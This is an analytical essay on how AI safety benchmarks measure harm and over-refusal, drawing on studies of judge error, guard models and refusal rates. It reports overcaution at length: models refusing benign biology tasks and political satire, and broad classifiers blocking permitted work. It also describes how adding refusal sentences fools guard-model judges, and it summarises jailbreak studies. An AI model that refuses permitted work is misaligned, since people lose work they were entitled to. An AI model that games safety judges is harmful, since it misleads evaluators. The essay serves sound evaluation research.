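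Changing only the prompts can still change how models rank. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the prompts of a 2024 benchmark to make them more realistic and began some with an appeal to authority. The same judge graded the English versions of both sets, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Kimi K2 scored 0.81 on the old prompts and 0.62 on the new ones, and fell from second to seventh among the twelve models that got to answer the prompts.

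Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 in every category because filters on their APIs blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Any model behind those filters would have scored the same, so the result is evidence only about the filters.

### Rankings and categories

Changing the scorer matters less when it leaves the models' order unchanged, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell found at the extremes of the ranking. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest of the 13 models in every combination they ranked, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model moved across nine rank positions, and a medical model and another finance model each moved across six. A buyer can rule out an abliterated model without a benchmark, but may well need one to choose between two middling models, whose order depends on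 the benchmark.

The researchers also checked whether category names such as "privacy" mean the same thing across benchmarks, using a test that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. If two benchmarks both measure privacy harms, their privacy rankings of the models should be similar, and more similar than the privacy and fraud rankings from a single benchmark. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

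| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
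| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, margins that small could easily reverse, so the size of the numbers matters more than which categories pass. In the first six rows, both correlations are around 0.8. Benchmarks rank models similarly on fraud, but a model's rank on fraud also largely predicts its rank on malware or physical harm. The scores in these categories may mostly reflect one general willingness to comply. In the last three rows, benchmarks that use the same category name rank the models quite differently. The researchers matched categories by name only and treat the analysis as exploratory.

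They then read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. One type of prompt asks how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. Some scorers penalize any substantial explanation, while others penalize an answer only if it gives steps that someone could follow. Scorers also disagreed about responses that refused but then explained a sensitive subject.

### "Harmful" prompts that are not harmful

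A harmful response rate is meaningful only if answering the prompts would do harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large study of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories in providers' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, judges had marked between 31% and 52% of the models' responses as harmful, and in categories such as adult content the figure reached 80% to 94%.

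The high attack success rates mean either that the models were very unsafe or that the prompts were not very harmful. In the adult content category, one prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps and another asks how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues found no reasonable reading of the policies that would prohibit answering either one. For prompts on political activities, Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as evidence that the models broke an explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten political prompts would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Most of the successful attacks must therefore have produced borderline or permitted answers.

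Harmless prompts in a set meant to be harmful also raise the scores of models that over-refuse. If a tenth of the prompts are acceptable, a model that refuses everything scores 100%, while one that correctly answers only that tenth scores 90%.

The way testers select prompts also affects how much judges agree. HarmEval's developers kept prompts that scored 0.7 or more on Perspective API, the toxicity classifier used in RealToxicityPrompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers disagreed most about answers to these prompts, with an average standard deviation of 19.7 points. The average was 10.7 points for StrongREJECT's prompts, which its developers chose for their specific, checkable answers. Rudely worded requests are not always dangerous, so selecting for toxic wording brings in many prompts whose answers are hard to classify.

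### Judges whose errors differ by model

Many researchers assume that using the same judge for every model makes a comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues show why it may not. Suppose that two models each truly fail on 10% of harmful requests. One judge grades both and catches 90% of the real failures. It wrongly flags 2% of Model A's good answers but 15% of Model B's, perhaps because Model B explains its refusals at length. For 1,000 responses from each model, the results are:

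| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 100 |
| Real failures that the judge flags | 90 | 90 |
| Good answers that the judge wrongly flags | 18 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Reported failure rate | 10.8% | 22.5% |

Model B looks more than twice as dangerous, though the two are equally safe. A larger test would only make the false difference more precise. In general:

reported rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (share of good answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

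Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve this for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

For Model B this gives (0.225 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 10%. The correction requires separate error rates for each model, which a tester can estimate by having people label a sample of each model's responses. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these rates and note that jailbreak studies rarely do. A judge's overall accuracy is not enough to make the correction. In an example from their paper, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two models that fail half the time, but its labels give failure rates of 46% and 60%.

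False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If a model failed on 0.5% of requests, and the judge caught every failure but also wrongly flagged 2% of the good answers, the reported rate would be about 2.5%, and about four-fifths of the flagged responses would be harmless. A very low published rate means the judge rarely raised false alarms. Fable 5.1's failure rate of 0.47% on claude.ai, for example, is too low for a judge that wrongly flags 2% of good answers. But the judge could still have missed failures. If it caught only half of them and raised no false alarms, it would report 0.47% for a model that failed 0.94% of the time.

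Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study in which two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often marked a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful. The judges seldom made this mistake with other models.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran one automated attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 using 520 harmful requests, then graded all 1,040 responses with each of eight evaluators from published papers. The first author also labelled every response following a written guideline.

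| Evaluator | Llama 2: attack success rate | Llama 3: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher using the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama 3 was the more robust model, and one using OpenAI Moderation could conclude the opposite. Only the Moderation difference was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly ones that produced fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which grades a response without the request, flagged 32 refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

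All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but the 112 disputed responses included 39 of the 48 that the human labeller counted as harmful. Most of the agreement was on responses that were easy to judge harmless. The labels come from one person and are more a reference point than a ground truth, but the evaluators also disagreed with one another about these 39 responses.

Even with a single judge, the success rate depends on which scores count as a success. When a judge graded responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Few researchers explain such choices. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Five papers included their own definition of harm, 23 had none, and most of the rest used one from earlier work or left it to the judge.

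### Mistaking refusal wording for safety

Early jailbreak studies used phrase lists designed to count an apology as proof of safety. Some trained classifiers have learned a weaker form of the same rule. Companies use classifiers called guard models to filter harmful content, and researchers also use them as judges. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models on responses that people had already labelled harmful. They added a refusal sentence to each response, left the harmful content intact, and checked whether the guard model's verdict changed from harmful to harmless.

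At least one of three added refusal sentences changed the verdict of the guard WildGuard on 37.7% of the harmful responses. Three neutral sentences did so for only 0.7%, so the cause was the refusal wording and not the addition of text. The refusal sentences changed the verdicts of two versions of another guard, GuardReasoner, on 21.7% and 16.0% of the responses.

The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A classifier trained on it can do well by treating refusal phrases as a sign of safety, because the set has no responses that refuse and then help. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses, including explanations and redirections, changed their verdicts in only about 5% of cases, close to their rates for neutral sentences.

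Current models produce such mixed responses, as Fable 5.1 did on questions about illegal substances. A guard that relied on refusal wording would have labeled some of those answers safe, making the model look safer than it was.

Judges can also label harmless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models on multiple-choice questions, and some then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, another guard model, labelled many of these useless replies unsafe. The training had mostly made these models incoherent, but a researcher who looked only at the scores would have concluded that it had made them dangerous.

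### How often and how bad

Most safety benchmarks would not measure the severity of harm even if their judges made no errors. A pass-fail test counts an insulting joke and a working plan for an attack as one failure each. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

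Pass-fail rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall in a category. If 1% of requests concern a subject and the model refuses 90% of them, then out of every 1,000 requests it receives, 10 concern that subject and it answers one of them. The researchers applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They took refusal rates from a 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

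Two of the four results in their main table do not match the inputs printed beside them. The table below shows the recomputed results, with their figures converted to answered requests per million.

| Category | Refusal rate, main table | Requests per million | Answered, as printed | Answered, recomputed | Answered, with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | About 10 | 11 | 11 |
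| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | About 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | About 11,500 | 1,533 | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | About 1,200 | 9,014 | 11,504 |

The paper's appendix gives refusal rates of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence, and the products are correct with those rates. In the main table, the two categories' refusal rates and results were evidently swapped, but their prevalence was not. The printed table implies that Haiku answers about ten times as many requests for violent content as for sexual content, but the corrected figures show roughly the reverse.

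The mistake does not affect the argument for weighting. Haiku's refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by about 17 percentage points, but it would answer about a thousand times as many requests for sexual content as for self-harm.

Weighting by prevalence can change the overall ranking of models, although Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking. It does so within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85.1% of requests across the four categories and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%. After weighting, Opus would answer about 20,000 of these requests per million and Llama about 13,700, because Opus refused fewer requests for sexual content, by far the most common category.

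The formula assumes that every response other than a refusal is harmful, so it would count a safe completion as a failure. Replacing the refusal rate with a harmless response rate would fix that. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble the requests people make in each category. If most real requests for sexual content are milder than the test prompts, a model's refusal rate on the test is weak evidence of how it handles them. Prevalence also varies between products, and Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is a biased sample. Prevalence may also depend on the model, since people who know that a chatbot refuses certain requests may take them elsewhere.

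The formula also leaves out severity. One useful answer about a biological weapon could matter more than all 11,504 answers about sexual content. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying by severity as well, and they illustrate this with copyright claims against a medium-sized chatbot service:

0.6% failure rate × 1% of queries × 0.2% chance of legal action × 3.65 million queries a year × $31,591 per case ≈ $14,000 a year

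They present this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, about $10,000. The 1% is the share of all queries that contain known jailbreak patterns, which they used because they had no figure for copyright requests. The $31,591 is the midpoint of past court awards on a logarithmic scale. An expected loss should use the ordinary average, which a few very large awards would raise considerably, so $31,591 is probably too low. The calculation is still useful because it separates the first number, which comes from the benchmark, from four others that no benchmark supplies.

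Their test of how models respond to American teenagers in distress shows how much the other factors can matter. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the threshold for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the usage and Claude 3%. A health agency would care about that total, while a parent choosing between the two models would care more about the rate.

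### Does the score measure capability instead?

A safety score might also rise simply because models are getting better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. They combined results from benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

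Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could improve either score just by training a larger model, and Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing".

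Jailbreak resistance, by contrast, correlated negatively with capability (−28% to −43%), so more capable models tended to resist somewhat less well. This counts in favor of refusal scores, at least under attack, because developers could not raise them just by making models more capable. It doesn't prove that the scores measure safety. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation does not by itself make a benchmark good, and a test that graded models at random would also have one.

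The relation between capability and safety may have changed since. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a correlation of +0.08 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks in 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 when they expanded the set to 41. The second figure's margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.60, and chance could explain the difference between the two. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful actions, reported a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general ability. None of these results is close to the 80% that Ren and colleagues found for ETHICS. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability differed in safety from one developer to another, which suggests that safety depends on developers' choices as well as on general ability.

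A model's capability can still affect its safety score because of how testers calculate the score. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks that take several steps and measures how much of each task it completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Wang and colleagues tested 18 models, and one of the weaker ones, Llama 3.1 8B, had the best safety score, 0.89. That score does not distinguish refusal from incompetence. If incompetence explains much of it, a more capable successor with the same inclinations would score worse.

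Wang and colleagues also found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. In an early set of seven models, the correlation between two of the benchmarks was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models it was +0.02. The same caution applies to other studies with few models, including Khan and Hadfield-Menell's, which had 13.

Averaging different tests into one safety score can hide disagreements between them. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a combined score from nine existing tests with a new test of whether models refuse harmful prompts, and the two rankings of models were almost unrelated. The older refusal tests agreed with the new one, but the combined score also included two content-moderation tests that ranked the models in roughly the opposite order.

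### What strict rubrics and fixed judges can do

Much of the disagreement in these studies comes from comparing scores produced with different prompts, judges and rubrics. Using the same ones for every model removes that source of variation, and some rubrics give more consistent scores than others. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, scores from the JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, varied by an average of only 5.6 points from one prompt set to another. Scores from HEx-PHI's scorer, which refers to a written policy, varied by 9.0 points, and those from the two looser scorers by about 14. Wan and colleagues similarly found that a judge with explicit criteria agreed best with the human labels. Its Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss's, was 0.81, compared with 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation.

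Large differences also show up whichever judge is used. Wan and colleagues tried a second attack, which alters the model itself, and its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first attack's under all eight evaluators. Almost any of these evaluators is therefore reliable enough to show whether a model has lost its safety training.

But a consistent score can still be wrong. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also varied little, because it failed nearly everything. A strict scorer has less room to vary when it flags few responses, so some of JailbreakBench's consistency may come from its low rates. Using the same judge for every model also does not make its errors equal across models, as the worked example shows. Evaluators have to check the judge against human labels for each model, and again as models change, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell warn that longer refusals and partial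 answers may cause errors in a judge that worked on older models.

Testers would also have to agree on what to hold constant. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found that HarmBench and StrongREJECT had standardized important parts of safety testing, but did not find a single broad protocol that had been applied consistently to the leading models. For now, a reader can compare the five Claude models in Anthropic's table with each other more confidently than with any model in OpenAI's table.

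## Does refusing more mean judging better?

Even with flawless prompts and a flawless judge, a model that refuses everything would earn a perfect refusal rate without any judgment. One way to measure judgment is to combine the refusal rate on harmful requests with the over-refusal rate in Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of benign requests refused

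J is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no benign ones. It is 1 − 1 = 0 for the model that refuses everything, and also 0 for a model that answers everything or decides by tossing a coin. A model that refuses benign requests more often than harmful ones has a negative J.

In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 has the higher J. If every permitted request that a model failed to complete counts as a refusal, J is 0.924 − 0.085 = 0.84 for Sonnet 5 and 0.890 − 0.002 = 0.89 for Opus 5.

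### The same task with different proteins

Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal, in 2023. Its 250 safe prompts are worded like unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. In 2024, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models they tested, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

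In these tests, a harmful prompt and a benign one can differ in subject, length and wording as well as in danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by using biology prompts in matched sets of three. The prompts in a set ask for the same kind of work, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and differ mainly in the target. The benign target is a human protein with no security flag. The borderline target comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens. The dual-use target is a toxin, or comes from an organism that requires the highest level of containment or that the US government regulates as a potential weapon.

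The 47 sets contain 141 prompts. In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models, and for most models a panel of three language models labelled the responses. A response counted as a refusal if it declined or deflected the task. Refusal rates across all the prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table lists eight of the models by refusal rate.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
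|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

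Kimi K2.6 refused the most and was barely better than chance at telling the dual-use prompts from the benign ones. Grok 4.20 was seventh by refusal rate but had the highest J. Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same J as Kimi for the opposite reason, since it answered nearly everything.

The three versions of Claude Opus are the clearest case of a refusal rate rising without any visible gain in judgment. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 more prompts than they did, 21 of them benign and two borderline. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, and J fell by 65%. The earlier versions already refused all the dual-use prompts, so those prompts could not show any improvement. Opus 4.7 might still be better at spotting disguised requests, which the researchers did not test.

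### What J leaves out

J depends on which requests the tester calls harmful. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench have a legitimate research purpose (a protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote), so it is debatable whether refusing them is always correct. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose, which any well-trained model should refuse. When they used these as the harmful set, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rose from 0.13 to 0.92, the second highest of the 19 models. It refused 96% of the clearly harmful prompts and helped with most of the ambiguous ones, which may be what a biologist would want. GPT-5.4 Mini's J fell from 0.38 to 0.06 because it refused only 11% of the clearly harmful prompts.

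Some findings hold with either harmful set. Grok has the highest J both times (0.79 and 0.97), Kimi stays below 0.1, and Opus 4.7 does worse than Opus 4.6. These findings are more reliable than the exact order of the models in between.

A yes-or-no count of refusals also misses partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help, with caveats or omissions, on 64%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 3% and helped in full with 93%. Their refusal rates are fairly similar, but Pro Preview usually held something back and Flash Lite almost never did. Nine of the 18 models in this analysis refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help on at least a tenth of them.

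Whether partial help is good or bad depends on what it contains. Both a successful safe completion and a complete protocol with a disclaimer would count as partial help. Weidener and colleagues did not grade how much useful detail the partial answers gave, leaving that for a later version of the benchmark.

The study has other limits. All five authors work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they treat refusals mainly as obstacles to automated research. They assigned the risk tiers by rule, using lists of organisms and toxins, and no expert reviewed each prompt to decide whether a refusal was warranted.

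The refusals may also come from a provider's filters instead of the model. The panel classified the reason for 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals as a reference to safety policy, and every Claude refusal on the 15 clearly harmful prompts was a blocked response. When the researchers tried four alternative system prompts on a smaller set, the refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models changed by between 27 and 87 points. The small change for Claude is what one would expect from a filter that ignores the system prompt. The Claude results therefore reliably describe what a biologist using Anthropic's API would have encountered in May 2026, but they are weak evidence about the models' own judgment.

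### Needless refusals and harmful help

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, avoided hidden filters by running open-weight models on their own computers. They measured how often each model refused benign prompts and how often it gave harmful help on toxic ones. The table gives results for four models on OR-Bench. Its last column is a variant of J that uses the harmless response rate in place of the refusal rate.

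| Model | Benign prompts refused | Harmful help on toxic prompts | Harmless response rate minus over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.70 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 0.48 |

Airavata, a model developed for India, refused far more benign prompts than Llama and still gave harmful help about 40 times as often. Across all the models, the correlation between the two kinds of error was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that how often a model refuses benign prompts is essentially no guide to how it handles harmful ones.

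That conclusion is too strong, because it depends heavily on Airavata, whose over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest. The paper's results table lists 22 models, although the text counts 21. Among the 21 models other than Airavata, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.38, so models that refused more benign prompts tended to give somewhat less harmful help. This agrees with what Cui and colleagues had found, though with so few models chance could still explain it. Refusing more may well go along with doing less harm on average.

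The 32B and 72B versions of Qwen-2.5 refused fewer than one in 200 benign prompts and gave no harmful help on the toxic ones. A developer can therefore reduce unnecessary refusals and harmful help at the same time, at least on prompts as easy to recognize as these.

The audit also shows why developers might prefer to count refusals. Two judges from different companies produced model rankings with a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful help. On one benchmark, one judge counted harmful help from Llama-3.1-8B on 0.11% of toxic prompts and the other on 1.12%.

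### Why trained models refuse harmless requests

Models sometimes refuse harmless prompts because of particular words in them. When asked how to kill a Python process, Llama 2 declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". Llama-3-8B refused a message from someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its rate for benign prompts overall. A likely explanation is that the hateful examples used for safety training often mention groups such as Jewish people, so the model learns to treat the mention as a warning sign.

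Training often does little to correct such a shortcut. Anthropic's researchers found in 2022 that a bare refusal can earn close to the full reward for harmlessness. Training penalizes the shortcut only if the data also contains harmless requests that look suspicious, and if the people or models grading the answers identify those refusals as mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from one developer resembled each other across sizes and generations more than they resembled other developers' models of the same size. This suggests that developers' training choices matter more than scale.

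Wording may not explain every needless refusal. In RefusalBench, the Claude models refused 10% of benign prompts to predict a protein's structure and 84% of those to design an enzyme, although all the prompts were about human proteins. Weidener and colleagues think the models or filters were reacting to how directly someone could use the result to cause harm. They did not test paraphrases, so they cannot rule out a reaction to particular words.

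A model or filter of this kind works as if it gave each request a suspicion score and refused everything above a threshold. If some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold raises the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. Only better information, such as a better understanding of what the request means or knowledge of who is asking, can raise the first rate without raising the second. A higher refusal rate on harmful requests can therefore come from better judgment or just from a lower threshold, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

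### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. To launch quickly, it prioritized how much misuse the new classifiers would catch and left their precision for later. It temporarily routed most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

How much this interfered with useful work depends on where it is measured. On Anthropic's benign prompts, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai. The classifiers intervened in under 5% of real sessions but on about 35% of the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a set of more than 1,000 professional tasks developed with over 250 industry experts.

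All these figures can be correct. A sensitive subject may be rare among users overall but make up all of a few users' work. If 2% of sessions came from biologists, and the classifiers interrupted all of those sessions and no others, biologists could not use Fable 5 for their work, yet the overall interruption rate would be only 2%. Long tasks also give a classifier more chances to intervene, and Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If each step of a harmless task had a 2% chance of triggering a classifier, independently of the others, a 20-step task would have a 33% chance of being interrupted.

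Refusals affected Fable 5's scores unevenly across Vals AI's tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that counting every refusal as a failure lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. By contrast, the security company Endor Labs met no refusals on 200 security-related coding tasks.

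A user on claude.ai lost less from such a refusal than these scores suggest, because Opus 4.8 answered instead and a notice explained the switch. On *Agents' Last Exam*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. By default, the API blocked the request and gave no answer.

A tester who counts refusals would miss an intervention that users aren't told about. The safeguard against helping to develop frontier AI models at first worked this way. Anthropic made it visible within days, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

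Anthropic has since narrowed some of these safeguards, but it still describes them as intentionally broad on its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. There it advises against using Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. The same page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. That advice is compatible with a low false positive rate if a false positive means a blocked request that Anthropic did not intend to block. Anthropic does intend to block a large fraction of dual-use biology, including drug design, so a chemist working on a new medicine could lose access without adding to the false positive rate. An over-refusal rate, like a harmlessness score, therefore depends on whose policy is used to decide what counts as a mistake.

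### Refusing to criticize governments

Biology filters at least aim at a serious danger. The danger is much harder to see in the requests tested for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions. The Board's researchers asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders, and compared the results for countries with strong and weak protection of free speech.

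In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor lists Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive jurisdictions, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as permissive ones. The models refused 14% of requests about the permissive group and 34% of those about the restrictive group. They refused 45% of requests about China, according to a commentary from the think tank AEI.

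The Board considers this kind of political criticism protected by international human rights law, so by its standard both rates measure over-refusal. The gap between them is harder to defend than the refusals. A developer might reasonably want a model to stay out of politics, but that policy should apply to every country. Some models refused to criticize Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the King of Thailand and cited Thai law, although the researchers sent their requests from Australia to models hosted mainly in the United States.

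A protest flyer could endanger a user in a country that punishes dissent, which might be a reason to refuse to write one. But that risk would better justify a warning, or a different answer for users in that country, than a refusal to someone in Australia. The Oversight Board used a small number of prompts and could not tell whether the gap came from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. It also found no significant difference in refusals when it asked the models for their opinions of governments instead of flyers and poems.

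### When a mistaken refusal is worth it

None of this shows that developers should always refuse less. Answering a dangerous request can do far more damage than refusing a harmless one, and J ignores the difference. Suppose that a request has probability *p* of leading to harm if the model answers it, that this harm would cost *H*, and that refusing a harmless request costs *R*. Answering has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Refusing is cheaper when:

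p > R / (R + H)

If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse any request whose probability of harm is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore refuse a request even when 99% of the people who send it are innocent. A developer who accepts that ratio should expect many complaints from innocent users, and those complaints alone would not show that the threshold was wrong.

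Most refusals can be mistaken even when a filter is very accurate, because harmful requests are rare. If one in 1,000 of a million requests on a sensitive subject is harmful, a filter that refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the benign ones will refuse 990 harmful requests and 19,980 benign ones. Its J is 0.97, higher than that of any model in the table from RefusalBench.

| | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
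|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Refused | 990 | 19,980 |
| Answered | 10 | 979,020 |

The filter refuses 20,970 requests, and 95% of those refusals are mistakes. It is still well worth having if one harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 needless refusals. Without the filter, the 1,000 harmful answers would be as bad as a million needless refusals. With it, the ten remaining harmful answers and the 19,980 needless refusals are together as bad as about 30,000 needless refusals. The filter makes things worse overall only if a harmful answer is less than about 20 times as bad as a needless refusal.

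J gives equal weight to a percentage point of either refusal rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a percentage point of benign requests is 999 times as many requests as a percentage point of harmful ones, so equal weights are right only if answering a harmful request is about 999 times as bad as refusing a benign one. If answering a harmful request is worse than that, J overrates models that do it, and if harmful requests are instead rarer, J overrates models that over-refuse.

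Applying this to RefusalBench could reverse the order of the leading models. Suppose that one request in 1,000 resembled the dual-use prompts, that answering any of these did harm, and that the rest resembled the benign ones. In a million requests, Grok 4.20 would answer 183 more harmful requests than Claude Opus 4.6 and make about 303,000 fewer needless refusals. Opus would be the better choice if answering one harmful request were worse than about 1,650 needless refusals, which is easy to believe when the harm is a biological weapon. However, both models refused all 15 of the clearly harmful prompts every time, so if only requests like those matter, Opus's extra refusals prevent no additional harm.

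Opus 4.7 refused more of the benign prompts than Opus 4.6 and exactly as many of the dual-use prompts, so it did no better on these prompts, however much worse a harmful answer is considered than a needless refusal. The severity of a harm justifies a lower threshold for refusing only if the lower threshold prevents more harmful answers.

The rule also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. If a user can find the same information in a textbook or get it from another model, *H* should include only the additional harm the answer makes possible, which may be close to zero. Anthropic argued that Fable 5 needed broad classifiers because its new abilities in biology and cybersecurity could give attackers help they could not find elsewhere. That argument is much weaker for a flyer about the King of Thailand.

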